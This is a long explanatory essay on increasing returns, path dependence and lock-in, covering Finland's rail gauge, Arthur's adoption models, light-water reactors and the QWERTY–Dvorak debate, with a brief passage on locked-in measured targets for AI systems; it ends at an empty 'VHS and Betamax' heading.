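# Increasing returns and path dependence as causes of technological and institutional lock-in

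## What lock-in is and what causes it

Finland's railways use a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 1,524 millimetres, which the country inherited from the Russian Empire in the nineteenth century. Sweden and most of Europe use 1,435 millimetres, so no train can run straight through from Finland to Sweden, and passengers have to change at Haparanda, just over the border, according to Railway News' *Finland Launches Tornio-Haparanda Passenger Rail After 30 Years*.

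The empire's original rails and wheels are gone, as is the empire itself. In a 2008 encyclopedia article, the economic historian Douglas Puffert points out that no gauge-specific equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use on the railways. The gauges outlasted the equipment because track and wheels have to fit each other. Railways almost never replace both at once, so new wheels are made to fit the existing track and new track is laid to fit the existing wheels. Changing the gauge now would be expensive. Radio Canada International's *Finland invests in future arctic rail link to Norwegian Sea* gives a preliminary ministry estimate of more than 1.5 billion euros for the track only as far as Oulu, a city in the north.

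Economists call such an outcome path dependent, meaning it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Nobody could work out Finland's railway gauge from the country's present traffic, terrain and trains without also knowing who ruled it when the first lines were built.

Early choices often persist because of increasing returns to adoption, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In *Increasing Returns*, the economist W. Brian Arthur contrasts this with hydroelectric power in Norway, where the good sites are used first, each further dam costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil. Railway gauges do show increasing returns, because each line built at 1,524 millimetres gives the builders of the next one a reason to match it. Increasing returns can also come from the supply side, when makers learn by producing and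 their product gets cheaper or better.

Lock-in is a state in which no single user gains by switching, even if all might gain by switching together or an alternative would have served them better. For example, a railway line in the middle of Finland that changed its track to the standard European gauge would connect with no other line.

### Four causes

Four causes account for much of lock-in. They often occur together, but each creates a different obstacle for people who want to leave a technology or institution.

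A network effect occurs when an option becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Someone who dislikes the messaging app that all their friends use can delete it quickly and for free, but will then miss their friends' messages. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this a direct network effect and distinguishes it from an indirect one, in which hardware attracts more and better software as more people own it. In either case, a newcomer has to compete with the installed base (all the users and equipment already committed to an option) and can lose even if its product is better.

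In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to stay off the app for four weeks. TikTok users wanted $55 on average if everyone else stayed on, and $39 if the other participating students at their university were also staying off. The $16 difference is a rough measure of how much they valued those students' presence on the app.

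Sunk investment is spending that its owner cannot recover after abandoning what it paid for. Suppose a household has an old boiler that costs 900 euros a year to run. A better system would cost 1,000 a year, made up of 600 in running costs and 400 for the purchase price spread over its life. The household is right to keep the boiler, because the money that bought it is gone either way. Once the boiler breaks down for good, a new one like it would cost 1,300 a year, including the same 400 for the purchase, so the better system is cheaper. A person held only by sunk investment can therefore switch without anyone else's agreement, either by waiting until the old equipment needs replacing or by paying extra to switch sooner.

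Complementary investments are equipment, skills, contracts or rules that are useful only with the option already in place. A photographer who owns six lenses that fit only one maker's cameras can switch to another maker's camera, but could not use the lenses with it. The switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to an alternative, and here it includes a second set of lenses. Klemperer traces switching costs to investments like these, which are specific to one seller and would have to be made again for the next. Waiting for the camera to wear out rarely avoids this cost, because the lenses seldom fail in the same year.

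A gateway does help. It is a device or rule that lets an old and a new standard work together, such as the photographer's adapter ring. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists such converters as one of four routes to compatibility, along with adopters converging without central direction, negotiation in a standards organization, and following a leader.

The last cause, which can operate without any equipment, is a coordination problem: a change is worthwhile only if enough others make it too. Suppose a club has always met on Tuesdays, but every member would now prefer Wednesdays. Anyone who turned up alone on a Wednesday would find an empty room, so they all keep coming on Tuesdays because the others do. A club could solve this with a few emails, but it is harder for strangers with money at stake. Puffert describes a study by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby of farmers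 who might give up chemical pesticides for a method that relies partly on predatory insects. Spray drifting from neighbouring fields often makes the method impossible, so a farmer who wants to change has to persuade the neighbours first. When there are many neighbours, the effort required often prevents the change.

Network effects often produce coordination problems, but a telephone network that suits all its users has network effects without a coordination problem. The student experiment found a situation that is harder to escape than the club's Tuesday meetings. On average, TikTok's users would have paid $24 to have all the participating students, including themselves, leave the app together. But a student whose classmates had left would still have wanted $39 to stay off it, whereas nobody in a club that has moved to Wednesdays wants to go back. Announcing that everyone was leaving would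 therefore not have been enough, and somebody would have had to enforce the agreement. Bursztyn and colleagues liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the agreement that would suit them all. The dollar figures may not apply to users in general, because students chose whether to take part, and only 57 percent of those who began the TikTok survey did.

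Money alone would free one person from some kinds of lock-in but not others. The household could buy a new boiler today, and the photographer could buy new lenses. Money would do little for the person whose friends are all on the other app, or for the farmer, unless it were enough to pay the others to move as well. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) draws a similar distinction. In their account, switching costs arise because a buyer wants his own purchases to be compatible with each other, and network effects arise because he wants to be compatible with other people. Where people choose one after another, the early choices constrain the later ones and create what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs".

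### David's three conditions

The best-known account of how these causes combine is the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which attributes the lock-in of the QWERTY keyboard to three features of the typewriting business in the 1890s.

One of David's conditions for lock-in was technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system work only with matching parts, as wheels do with rails, or a typist's trained fingers with a particular keyboard layout. Another was increasing returns to scale in use, meaning that the whole system costs each user less as more people share it. The third was quasi-irreversible investment, which resembles the boiler example but includes skills as well as machines. Such investment is only quasi-irreversible because people can always retrain or rebuild, at some expense. David thought the typists' training mattered more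 than the typewriters, which manufacturers could adapt cheaply.

Durable equipment on its own delays a switch only until it wears out. Puffert calls this the "most trivial" form of path dependence. When the boiler fails, the household has to buy something anyway, so the old system no longer has an advantage. Interrelatedness can preserve that advantage. Suppose the old boiler works only with the radiators already in the house, the better system needs different ones, and scrapping sound radiators would cost the equivalent of 350 euros a year. When the boiler fails, the better system now costs 1,350 euros a year, against 1,300 for another boiler of the old type, so the household keeps the old system. When the radiators fail some years later, the boiler is nearly new, and switching would mean scrapping it, so the household faces much the same choice. It can go on replacing parts indefinitely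 without ever changing the system, although it would have chosen the better one if it were starting from an empty house.

Gradual change is impractical because the parts must match. A household can replace everything at once, but a railway that does so must still connect with its neighbours. Puffert explains that a line gains from sharing a gauge with the lines it connects to, which is a form of increasing returns. Its owner is therefore reluctant to convert unless the other owners do too, and rapid change is expensive because the cost of getting them all to agree is added to the cost of the work.

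### Where the idea came from

Parts of this idea go back at least to 1890, when the English economist Alfred Marshall considered what would happen if every firm in a market had increasing returns. He guessed that "whatever firm first gets a good start" would win, a remark that Arthur quotes. Marshall's difficulty was that any of the firms might win, and economists at the time had no way to deal with a problem that had several possible answers.

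In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen asked why Britain, which had built its railways first, still moved coal in what he called "silly little bobtailed carriages". He answered that the terminals, tracks and shunting yards had been built for small wagons, so Britain was penalized for having taken the lead. Marvin Frankel in 1955 and Charles Kindleberger in 1964 developed this point about interlocking equipment. Puffert, who worked as David's research assistant on the 1985 paper, treats David's early work as partly the culmination of that line of work.

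Arthur started instead from positive feedback, an idea he borrowed from the natural sciences, in which a small lead helps produce a larger one. He treated the growth of a market as a process that chance events could push toward one outcome or another. By Arthur's account, four leading journals rejected his 1983 paper over six years because increasing returns seemed rare and not quite economics. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. David had read the work in draft and drew on it in 1985, so the two lines of work were connected before most economists had heard of either. Puffert thinks Veblen's example of coal wagons supports David's emphasis on interlocking parts and hard-to-reverse spending, which is broader than Arthur's focus on increasing returns.

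The term "lock-in" has caused confusion because it sounds like a criticism. A marble dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it lands, but one dropped into an egg box settles in whichever hollow it reaches and stays there until somebody shakes the box. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) uses "lock-in" for the marble in its hollow. He allows that the hollow may be the best in the box, so something locked in is not necessarily worse than the alternatives. On David's reading, his critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis use the term for a state that everyone knows they would profit from leaving, even after paying the full cost of the move. David replies that rational people would not stay in such a state long enough for it to be of interest.

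In David's usage, lock-in ends only when something from outside disturbs it. His example is American telecommunications, where microwave transmission, new in the 1950s, undermined a long-standing system of regulation that eventually ended with the break-up of AT&T, the dominant telephone company. This was a case of displacement, in which another option replaces an entrenched one in most of its uses.

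Finland is still at the planning stage. In April 2025 its government proposed 20 million euros to plan European-gauge track from the Swedish border. The transport minister, Lulu Ranne, linked the project to military mobility and security of supply in the Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Spending limits session makes historic decision to launch Rail Nordica planning project* (2025). By September 2026 the government had authorised 46 million euros, which allows planning to continue to Oulu and Rovaniemi, according to Saarela's *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun* (2026). Converting the whole network remains unfeasible, according to RailTech's *Full migration to standard gauge out of the question for Finland*.

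### Measured targets

A measured target can become locked in, much as a railway gauge can. Such a target is a number that people set a system or organization to improve in place of a goal that is harder to measure, as exam results stand in for learning. The number and the goal usually diverge somewhere, and the gap matters more the harder anyone works to improve the number. This bears on artificial intelligence because developers can set AI systems to improve such numbers, and a capable system may optimize them very hard. The damage depends partly on whether people can still change the number after they notice the gap. If a company can replace it with a better one the following week, a poor choice does little harm. But if by then lenders have written the number into contracts, staff have trained on it and other firms have built software that relies on it, everyone may agree that it is the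 wrong number and still keep using it, perhaps without anyone ever having decided to depend on it. This raises the questions of which causes of lock-in would apply to AI systems that optimize measured targets, and what has ended lock-in in the past.

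## How an early lead becomes permanent in models of adoption

A market can settle on one technology without anyone choosing it for the whole market. Arthur showed how this can happen in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and its revised version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model requires only two types of user, payoffs that rise with adoption, and a random order of arrival.

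### A race between two technologies

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, are replacing an old one. Users keep their old equipment until it fails, then have to buy A or B immediately and stay with it. Half of the users, called R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S-agents, prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them, but buyers get none of the improvements made after their purchase. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract users.

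In Puffert's version of the model from the 1989 article, a user's favourite technology is worth 10 units at the start and the other is worth 8. Each adoption adds 0.1 to the value of the technology adopted.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 0.1 × past adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × past adoptions of B |
| S user | 8 + 0.1 × past adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × past adoptions of B |

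As long as A and B have similar numbers of users, everyone takes their favourite. A's lead over B therefore rises by one whenever an R user arrives and falls by one whenever an S user does. Because the two types are equally common and arrive in random order, the lead follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one dollar on each toss of a fair coin.

The pattern changes once one technology leads by more than 20 users. An S user's natural preference for B is worth 2 units and each adoption adds 0.1, so a lead of 20 for A cancels the preference. If A has 80 users and B has 60, for example, an S user would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B. After one more adoption of A, the next S user will take A too. From then on every new user takes A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. Arthur calls these two limits absorbing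 barriers because a walk that crosses one never returns.

One technology is certain to win eventually. A fair random walk takes an average of 400 steps (20 × 20) to get 20 away from its starting point, so the race typically stays open for several hundred adoptions. If the natural preference were worth 4 units instead of 2, the barriers would be at 40 and the average would be 1,600 steps. While the race is open, A's chance of winning depends only on its current lead. It is 50 percent when the two are level and 75 percent when A is 10 ahead.

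An observer who knew every number in the table could therefore predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. The winner depends on the order in which adopters happened to arrive. Arthur calls such details "historical small events", meaning anything outside the observer's knowledge.

Chance matters this much only because the two types of user are equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the race as a gambling problem, also covers the case where one type is more common. If 55 percent of users were R types, A would win about 98 percent of the time, and even at 52 percent it would win more than 80 percent of the time.

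Increasing returns also matter. If returns diminished instead, as with Norway's dams, and each adoption made a technology worth 0.1 less, even R users would choose B once A led by more than 20 adoptions. A's lead would then shrink, and the market would end up evenly split regardless of the order in which users arrived.

### What it costs to reverse a lead

Now suppose that A has won and a government wants to bring B back. When A is 30 ahead, an S user gets 1 unit more from A than from B, so a subsidy of just over 1 would get that user to choose B. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to be just over 8, and the smaller one would have no effect.

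Paying only the S users would not be enough to put B ahead. R users would go on taking A as fast as S users took B, and the lead would go back to wandering up and down. To bring it down steadily, the government would also have to pay the R users, who each cost 4 units more than an S user. On average it would spend about 25 units to bring a lead of 30 down to 20, and about 484 to bring a lead of 100 down to 20. The total grows much faster than the lead because a larger lead means more users to pay and a higher payment to each.

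Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, when a little support can still decide which technology prevails. He also doubts that a government could use subsidies to keep two competing technologies, such as road and rail freight, in balance. A small subsidy will not revive the technology that has fallen behind, and a large one may drive out the other.

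These results depend on how long the technologies keep improving. If both stopped after 15 adoptions, neither could gain more than 1.5 units from experience. That is less than the natural preference of 2, so R users would always take A, S users would always take B, and the two would share the market indefinitely. If both stopped after 50 adoptions, A could shut B out only by getting more than 20 ahead before B had 30 users. One technology would shut out the other this way in fewer than one race in ten. Arthur acknowledges in general terms that both technologies can survive when the gains from experience run out.

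### When everyone chooses the worse technology

In the race between A and B, R users are better off if A wins and S users if B wins, so neither outcome is a mistake. Arthur's 1989 article uses another set of payoffs to show that a market can also settle on a technology that is worse for almost everybody. In this version all users are alike, and A is worth 10 units plus 0.1 for each past adoption, while B is worth 4 units plus 0.3 for each past adoption.

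The first user would get 10 units from A and 4 from B, and so takes A. The next would get 10.1 from A and still 4 from B, since nobody has adopted B, and takes A too. Every later user does the same, and chance plays no part. Yet B is the better technology when both have the same number of past adoptions and that number is above 30. If the first 100 users all took B, they would receive 1,885 units in total, compared with 1,495 if they all took A.

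Better information would not help these users, because each one's payoff depends only on earlier adoptions. Even somebody who knows exactly how good B could become does best by choosing A. Early users of B would improve it for later users but would get a lower payoff than A offers, and the later users have no way to pay them in advance.

A company that owned B could do so on their behalf. David's critics Liebowitz and Margolis made this argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995). As Puffert recounts it, the owner would sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. The first user needs a subsidy of 6 units to give up A, the next needs 5.7, and the subsidies shrink to nothing after 20 users, when B is worth 10 units, the same as A, which is still worth only 10 because it has no users. The owner can then charge for B's growing advantage and, leaving interest aside, will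 have recovered the 63 units spent on subsidies by the forty-first user.

The same campaign costs more if it starts late. Once A has 50 users, it is worth 15 units to the next one. Even if A gained no more users after that, the owner of B would have to subsidize 37 users, at a total cost of about 207 units, and would not break even until about the seventy-fifth user. The owner would therefore need more money and more certainty about B's future.

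Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that lock-in to an error that people could profitably correct rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". Their argument is strong where the better technology has an owner who knows it is better. Puffert replies that people seldom know in time that a new technology is better. Someone has to predict that B will improve three times as fast as A while B still has no users and looks less than half as good. An investor who makes that judgement about ten technologies may be right about only one.

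The owner of A can cut prices too. In the example, each unit A's owner takes off the price adds a unit to the subsidy B's owner must pay per user. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) finds that temporary price cuts can keep a newcomer out permanently. Many technologies and conventions, such as calendars, also have no owner who could subsidize a new one in the hope of charging people for it later.

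Arthur considered giving pioneers something like a patent, so that later users would have to compensate them. But he thought latecomers could easily get round a right that covered only one version of a technology, and a right covering something as broad as steam propulsion would stop other people from exploring that technology.

### The Pólya urn

Increasing returns do not always end with a single winner. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

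After the first draw, two of the three balls have the same colour, so the second draw has a two-thirds chance of being that colour. After two draws, the added balls are equally likely to be both red, both blue, or one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, the number of added red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100.

Each new ball also matters less than the one before. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more can change the red share by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles, but it is as likely to settle near 10 percent as near 50 percent. A new urn would settle at a quite different share, which would be just as stable.

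The urn describes a market in which each buyer copies one randomly chosen past buyer, and both products survive. Now suppose each buyer asks three past buyers and follows the majority. If 60 percent of past buyers own the red product, the next buyer will choose it with a probability of about 65 percent. Because the leader's chance of winning the next buyer is now greater than its existing share, that share tends to rise, which raises the chance further, and in the long run one product takes practically the whole market.

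Arthur studied urns of this more general kind with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. In his foreword to Arthur's collected papers (1994), the economist Kenneth Arrow singled out this work for showing how much random deviations can matter in the long term.

### Waiting for others to move

In Arthur's model, users can ignore what later users will choose because it does not affect them. A firm choosing a technical standard has to consider later choices, because it will have to work with whatever other firms choose next. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner asked whether an industry could stay on an old standard when a better one was available.

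In this model, firms with identical preferences and complete information cannot get stuck on an old standard when they would all be better off on a new one. If two firms decide in turn and cannot reverse their decisions, the second would rather follow the first to the new standard than be left alone on the old one. The first firm knows this, so it adopts the new standard.

The reasoning fails when firms are unsure whether others would follow them. Suppose each of two firms earns 10 while both use the old standard and would earn 13 if both used the new one, but a firm that moved alone would earn only 4. Each would follow if the other moved, but neither knows this about the other, and each puts the chance of being followed at one half. Moving first is then worth 8.5 on average, less than 10, so both keep the old standard. Either would have moved if it had put the chance above two-thirds. Farrell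 and Saloner call this excess inertia.

Talking might solve the problem for these two firms, since neither gains by hiding its enthusiasm. Coordinating would be harder with hundreds of firms, or if some stood to lose from the change. Arthur pointed out in a 1989 article that rational expectations about later users' choices can also strengthen the tendency to lock-in, because people who expect A to win and want to be compatible with the winner have a reason to buy A now.

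In their 1986 article, Farrell and Saloner added an installed base. When users can only switch gradually, the first to move bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, which again produces excess inertia. But a market can also switch when it shouldn't, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. Suppose 50 newcomers would each gain 3 units of benefit by adopting a new standard, while 100 owners of older equipment would each lose 2 as suppliers stopped serving them. The newcomers would gain 150 units and the owners would lose 200, but the change goes ahead because only the newcomers are choosing. A market with a network effect may therefore move too early or too late, and knowing that the effect exists is not enough to predict which.

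Compatibility would reduce both problems, but Farrell and Klemperer argue that dominant firms with a large installed base often make more money from products that do not work with their rivals'. They think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour public policies that encourage compatibility.

### Light-water reactors

The best-known historical case of lock-in through learning is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant and now dominates nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan used its history to illustrate theories like Arthur's. Cowan says light water is reputed to be inferior to other reactor technologies, and attributes its dominance largely to the United States Navy's early adoption and heavy development of it.

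John Lindberg gives a fuller account in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In the first decade of civilian nuclear power no design dominated, and gas-cooled reactors seemed the likely winners. Operators could refuel them while they were running, which made them suitable for producing plutonium for weapons. Military interest then shifted to propulsion. The US Navy tried a pressurized-water reactor, a kind of light-water reactor, and a sodium-cooled one, which had superior characteristics but proved less reliable in the submarine USS *Seawolf*. Rear-Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful influence on the programme, strongly favoured pressurized water.

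Operators then learned to run the reactors the navy had chosen for more of the year, suppliers and skilled workers specialized in them, and regulators wrote rules with them in mind. Lindberg thinks the detailed, legalistic American approach to regulation is a particular obstacle to other designs. Such rules, the suppliers' factories and the workers' skills are all complementary investments.

This history differs from Arthur's model in two respects. First, gas-cooled reactors led in the number of early power stations, but light water had the advantage of experience and money from a neighbouring field. Second, that advantage did not come from a series of small chance events among buyers. Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, credits light water's early success to military research and close ties between industry and government.

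Public money was also plentiful. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about a fifth of federal research spending just after the Second World War, and power reactors took around 40 percent of its research budget on average. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. The study estimates, with high uncertainty, that this subsidy was worth at least as much through 2005 as all the commission's research on civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972.

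Light water therefore had a sponsor, the navy, which Arthur's model rules out. Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind a sponsor that owns a technology and hopes to profit from it. An owner hoping to profit from selling electricity reactors has a reason to back the design that will be best at producing electricity. The navy had no such reason, because it needed a reliable engine for submarines. A sponsor with some other goal can make lock-in to an inferior technology more likely.

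The inferiority of light water is still disputed. Lindberg points to its inefficient use of fuel and the waste it leaves. An undated commentary in Nuclear Engineering International defends the utilities that keep choosing it, arguing that water-cooled reactors have run safely and reliably for more than 50 years and that there is no evidence advanced designs would be easier to build. The first plant of any new type is usually harder to build, and few utilities want to take that risk. Most of the small reactors that the commentary surveys are also water-cooled, and the developers of Nuward, a French one, decided to redesign it around proven components after talking to customers.

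This is a good reason for a utility to buy a light-water reactor today, but it is not evidence against lock-in. The users in Arthur's model also choose the best option available to them, and the commentary itself describes supply chains, skilled workers and regulation that rival designs may not match for decades. Light-water reactors have a long record of safe operation partly because so many utilities bought them. To show that light water was the better choice from the beginning, someone would need to compare it with a rival that had received as much money and as many years of operation, and no such rival exists. According to the commentary, governments' present support for demonstration projects is probably not enough to bring about a change of reactor type, and water-cooled reactors will probably dominate in most countries for longer than most of its readers will live.

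## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over inefficient lock-in

QWERTY, the standard English-language keyboard layout, is named after the first six letters of its top row. Keyboards are much easier to compare than nuclear reactors, since the light-water reactor has no equally developed rival. Lewin (2001) points out in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* that people mainly want speed and accuracy from a typewriter, and that anyone can measure both. This helped make QWERTY the main test case for the claim that markets lock in inferior technologies.

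### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see the result. Two typebars struck in quick succession could jam near the printing point, and every later keystroke then printed the same letter again. In David's account, Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

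The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Some rivals had no typebars to jam, and David considers their keyboards more sensible. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell over 70 percent of English words.

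According to David, QWERTY prevailed over rival layouts because of touch typing. Until the late 1880s, typists searched for the keys and used about four fingers. Touch typists memorized the positions, and schools and manuals taught the method first on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Few employers had a reason to teach another layout at their own expense, since a trained typist could take the skill to another firm.

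Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option. Their machines had never needed the layout, but it was easier to adapt machines than to retrain typists.

Popular histories tell a simpler story, in which QWERTY triumphed at a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, on a Remington, beat Louis Taub, on a rival machine called the Caligraph. David's critics Liebowitz and Margolis looked through old newspapers and found that such contests were common and that Remington did not always win. In their *Reason* article "Typing Errors" (1996), they describe a demonstration in Brooklyn in February 1889 at which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph. They infer that QWERTY faced serious competition and won because no other keyboard was better.

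Puffert replies that David's explanation depends on typing lessons, so one contest matters little to it. If manufacturers had trained typists for the offices they sold to, the maker of a rival keyboard could have supplied typists along with its machines. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that manufacturers could have done this, but Puffert says they give no evidence that any did in the years when QWERTY took over. David has some evidence for his account, though Puffert calls it less than conclusive.

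### Trials of the Dvorak keyboard

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented a layout that puts the most common letters in the home row and divides the work more evenly between the hands. David's 1985 article repeated a claim that US Navy experiments had shown that the cost of retraining typists on it could be recovered within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They had trouble finding the Navy's report and eventually got a copy from Dvorak International.

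The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed rose from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, took further training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent.

However, the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Because people improve with practice, the averaging raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed and lowered its measured final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the change to the starting speed alone cut the measured gain by almost half. The report also does not explain how the Navy chose the typists. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, and by one later account he ran the trial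 himself.

Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, tested the Dvorak keyboard against QWERTY for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept practising Dvorak while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill trained further on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching.

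Strong's study used a small sample of twenty typists, and Lewin, who is sympathetic to Liebowitz and Margolis, notes that even they do not consider it faultless. The study was also about whether employers should retrain their current typists, which is a different question from which layout a beginner should learn, because a beginner has no earlier speed to regain.

Later research mostly finds a small advantage for Dvorak. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, ran a computer simulation of a skilled typist's hands and found Dvorak 5.4 percent faster. They also cite a calculation from keystroke timings that put the advantage at 2.6 percent and another that put it at no more than 11 percent. They explain that QWERTY does fairly well because typists often alternate hands, which is quick. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight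 experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and they were 4 percent faster on Dvorak. This test differs from ordinary typing, but it allowed West to compare the same people on both layouts. According to Puffert, Norman later put QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10 percent.

A small gain in typing speed takes a long time to make up for the hours spent retraining. In a 1973 study that Liebowitz and Margolis describe in Reason, six typists at the manufacturer Western Electric spent 104 hours learning Dvorak and ended up 2.6 percent faster than they had been on QWERTY. At that rate, they would have to type for 4,000 hours to make up the training time, which is about two years of full-time work or 11 years at an hour a day. The comparison also favors Dvorak, since another 104 hours of practice on QWERTY would probably have made the typists faster too.

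### Why the letters are where they are

A layout that is slightly slow on a modern keyboard may have been an excellent design for Sholes's machine. Kay (2013) tested this in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* by simulating how often different layouts would have risked a jam.

The typebars on the early Remingtons hung in a ring, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. Numbers and punctuation marks separated some of the letters, but there were too few to separate them all. Kay listed the neighbouring letters on an 1896 Remington and counted how often they occur together in Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

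With QWERTY, a risky pair comes up about once every 860 words. H and N are neighbours, for example, but although both are common, they seldom appear together outside names such as John. An alphabetical keyboard on the same machine would have put W next to O, as in "would", and produced a risky pair every 14 words. The Dvorak layout would have put W next to H, as in "when", and produced one every 27 words.

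Kay concludes that QWERTY was no accident and succeeded on technical merit. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, reject the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, and want economists to stop treating QWERTY as the model case of path dependence. Their evidence makes it hard to call the original design a mistake. But David also thought that Sholes arranged the letters to prevent jams. He asked why the layout outlasted the machine it suited, which the number of jams on an 1896 Remington cannot explain.

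Galbraith and Kay also found a letter from November 1872 by Sholes's business partner, James Densmore, who was trying out a newly rearranged keyboard. Densmore complained that "I had to unlearn as well as learn", but he was getting used to the layout by the end of the letter, his second on the machine. He also thought it better for all the machines to be alike. Densmore had noticed both the effort of retraining and the benefit of a common standard when hardly any typewriters existed. Changing layouts took him about two letters, whereas the touch typists of 1956 needed more than 25 days.

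### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can last. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* they distinguish three degrees of path dependence, according to whether the lasting choice did harm and whether anyone could have avoided that harm. They illustrate the degrees with imaginary versions of the contest between VHS and Betamax, two incompatible formats for home video recorders.

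| Degree | What it means | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm. | The formats are equally good, and VHS happens to win. |
| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. | Buyers settle on VHS before anyone can tell that Betamax will become much better. |
| Third | People could have known about a better outcome and achieved it, but did not. | Most buyers prefer Betamax, but none of them knows that the others do, so a slim early lead for VHS grows until it takes the market. |

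Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree as a market failure. They ask whether an error was remediable, meaning that some workable arrangement would have left people better off after all its costs, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. If organizing millions of video owners would cost more than the owners would gain from a better format, keeping the old format is efficient by this standard.

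If the Navy was right that the cost of retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard was recovered in ten days, QWERTY would be a case of third-degree path dependence, meaning an inefficient outcome that could have been avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that retraining would then have repaid its cost at least 23 times in a year, and they doubt that employers with large typing pools would have passed up such a return. Once the Navy trial is discredited, there is little reason to think that employers missed a worthwhile investment.

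*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) replies that much of this reasoning is circular. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David answers that the question assumes markets correct their own mistakes, which is the point in dispute. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what the others already do, may not be the best for all of them together. An insurance company that switched alone would have to retrain every typist it hired from elsewhere and would lose that investment whenever one left, whereas new recruits would arrive already trained if every firm had switched.

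David also objects that his critics assume the existing outcome is close to the best one and leave it to others to prove otherwise. He thinks that to establish path dependence, one need only show that more than one lasting outcome was possible and that whatever decided between them had little to do with the consequences that matter now. Showing a market failure takes further evidence. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, see this as a retreat. They complain that David and others now deny that their theories need empirical support, yet still claim that they matter for policy. The complaint has some force, because David's 1985 article said that competition had led the industry to "the wrong system", though Puffert considers that remark a minor part of the argument.

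Puffert's replies are more useful for deciding what the three degrees leave out. Because foresight is usually poor, most of the cases that interest economists had no remedy at the time, and Liebowitz and Margolis would put them in the second degree. But the loss is still real. If QWERTY slows a typist by 5 percent, it does so whether or not anyone in 1890 could have predicted it. Puffert's strongest candidate for the third degree is Britain's small coal wagons, and he thinks that even if they don't qualify, they show how large a second-degree loss can be.

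He also points out that the three degrees ignore who wins and who loses. Arthur's race between two evenly matched technologies would count as a harmless case of the first degree, but it would not seem harmless to users who preferred the losing technology or to a company that had staked its business on it.

### VHS and Betamax

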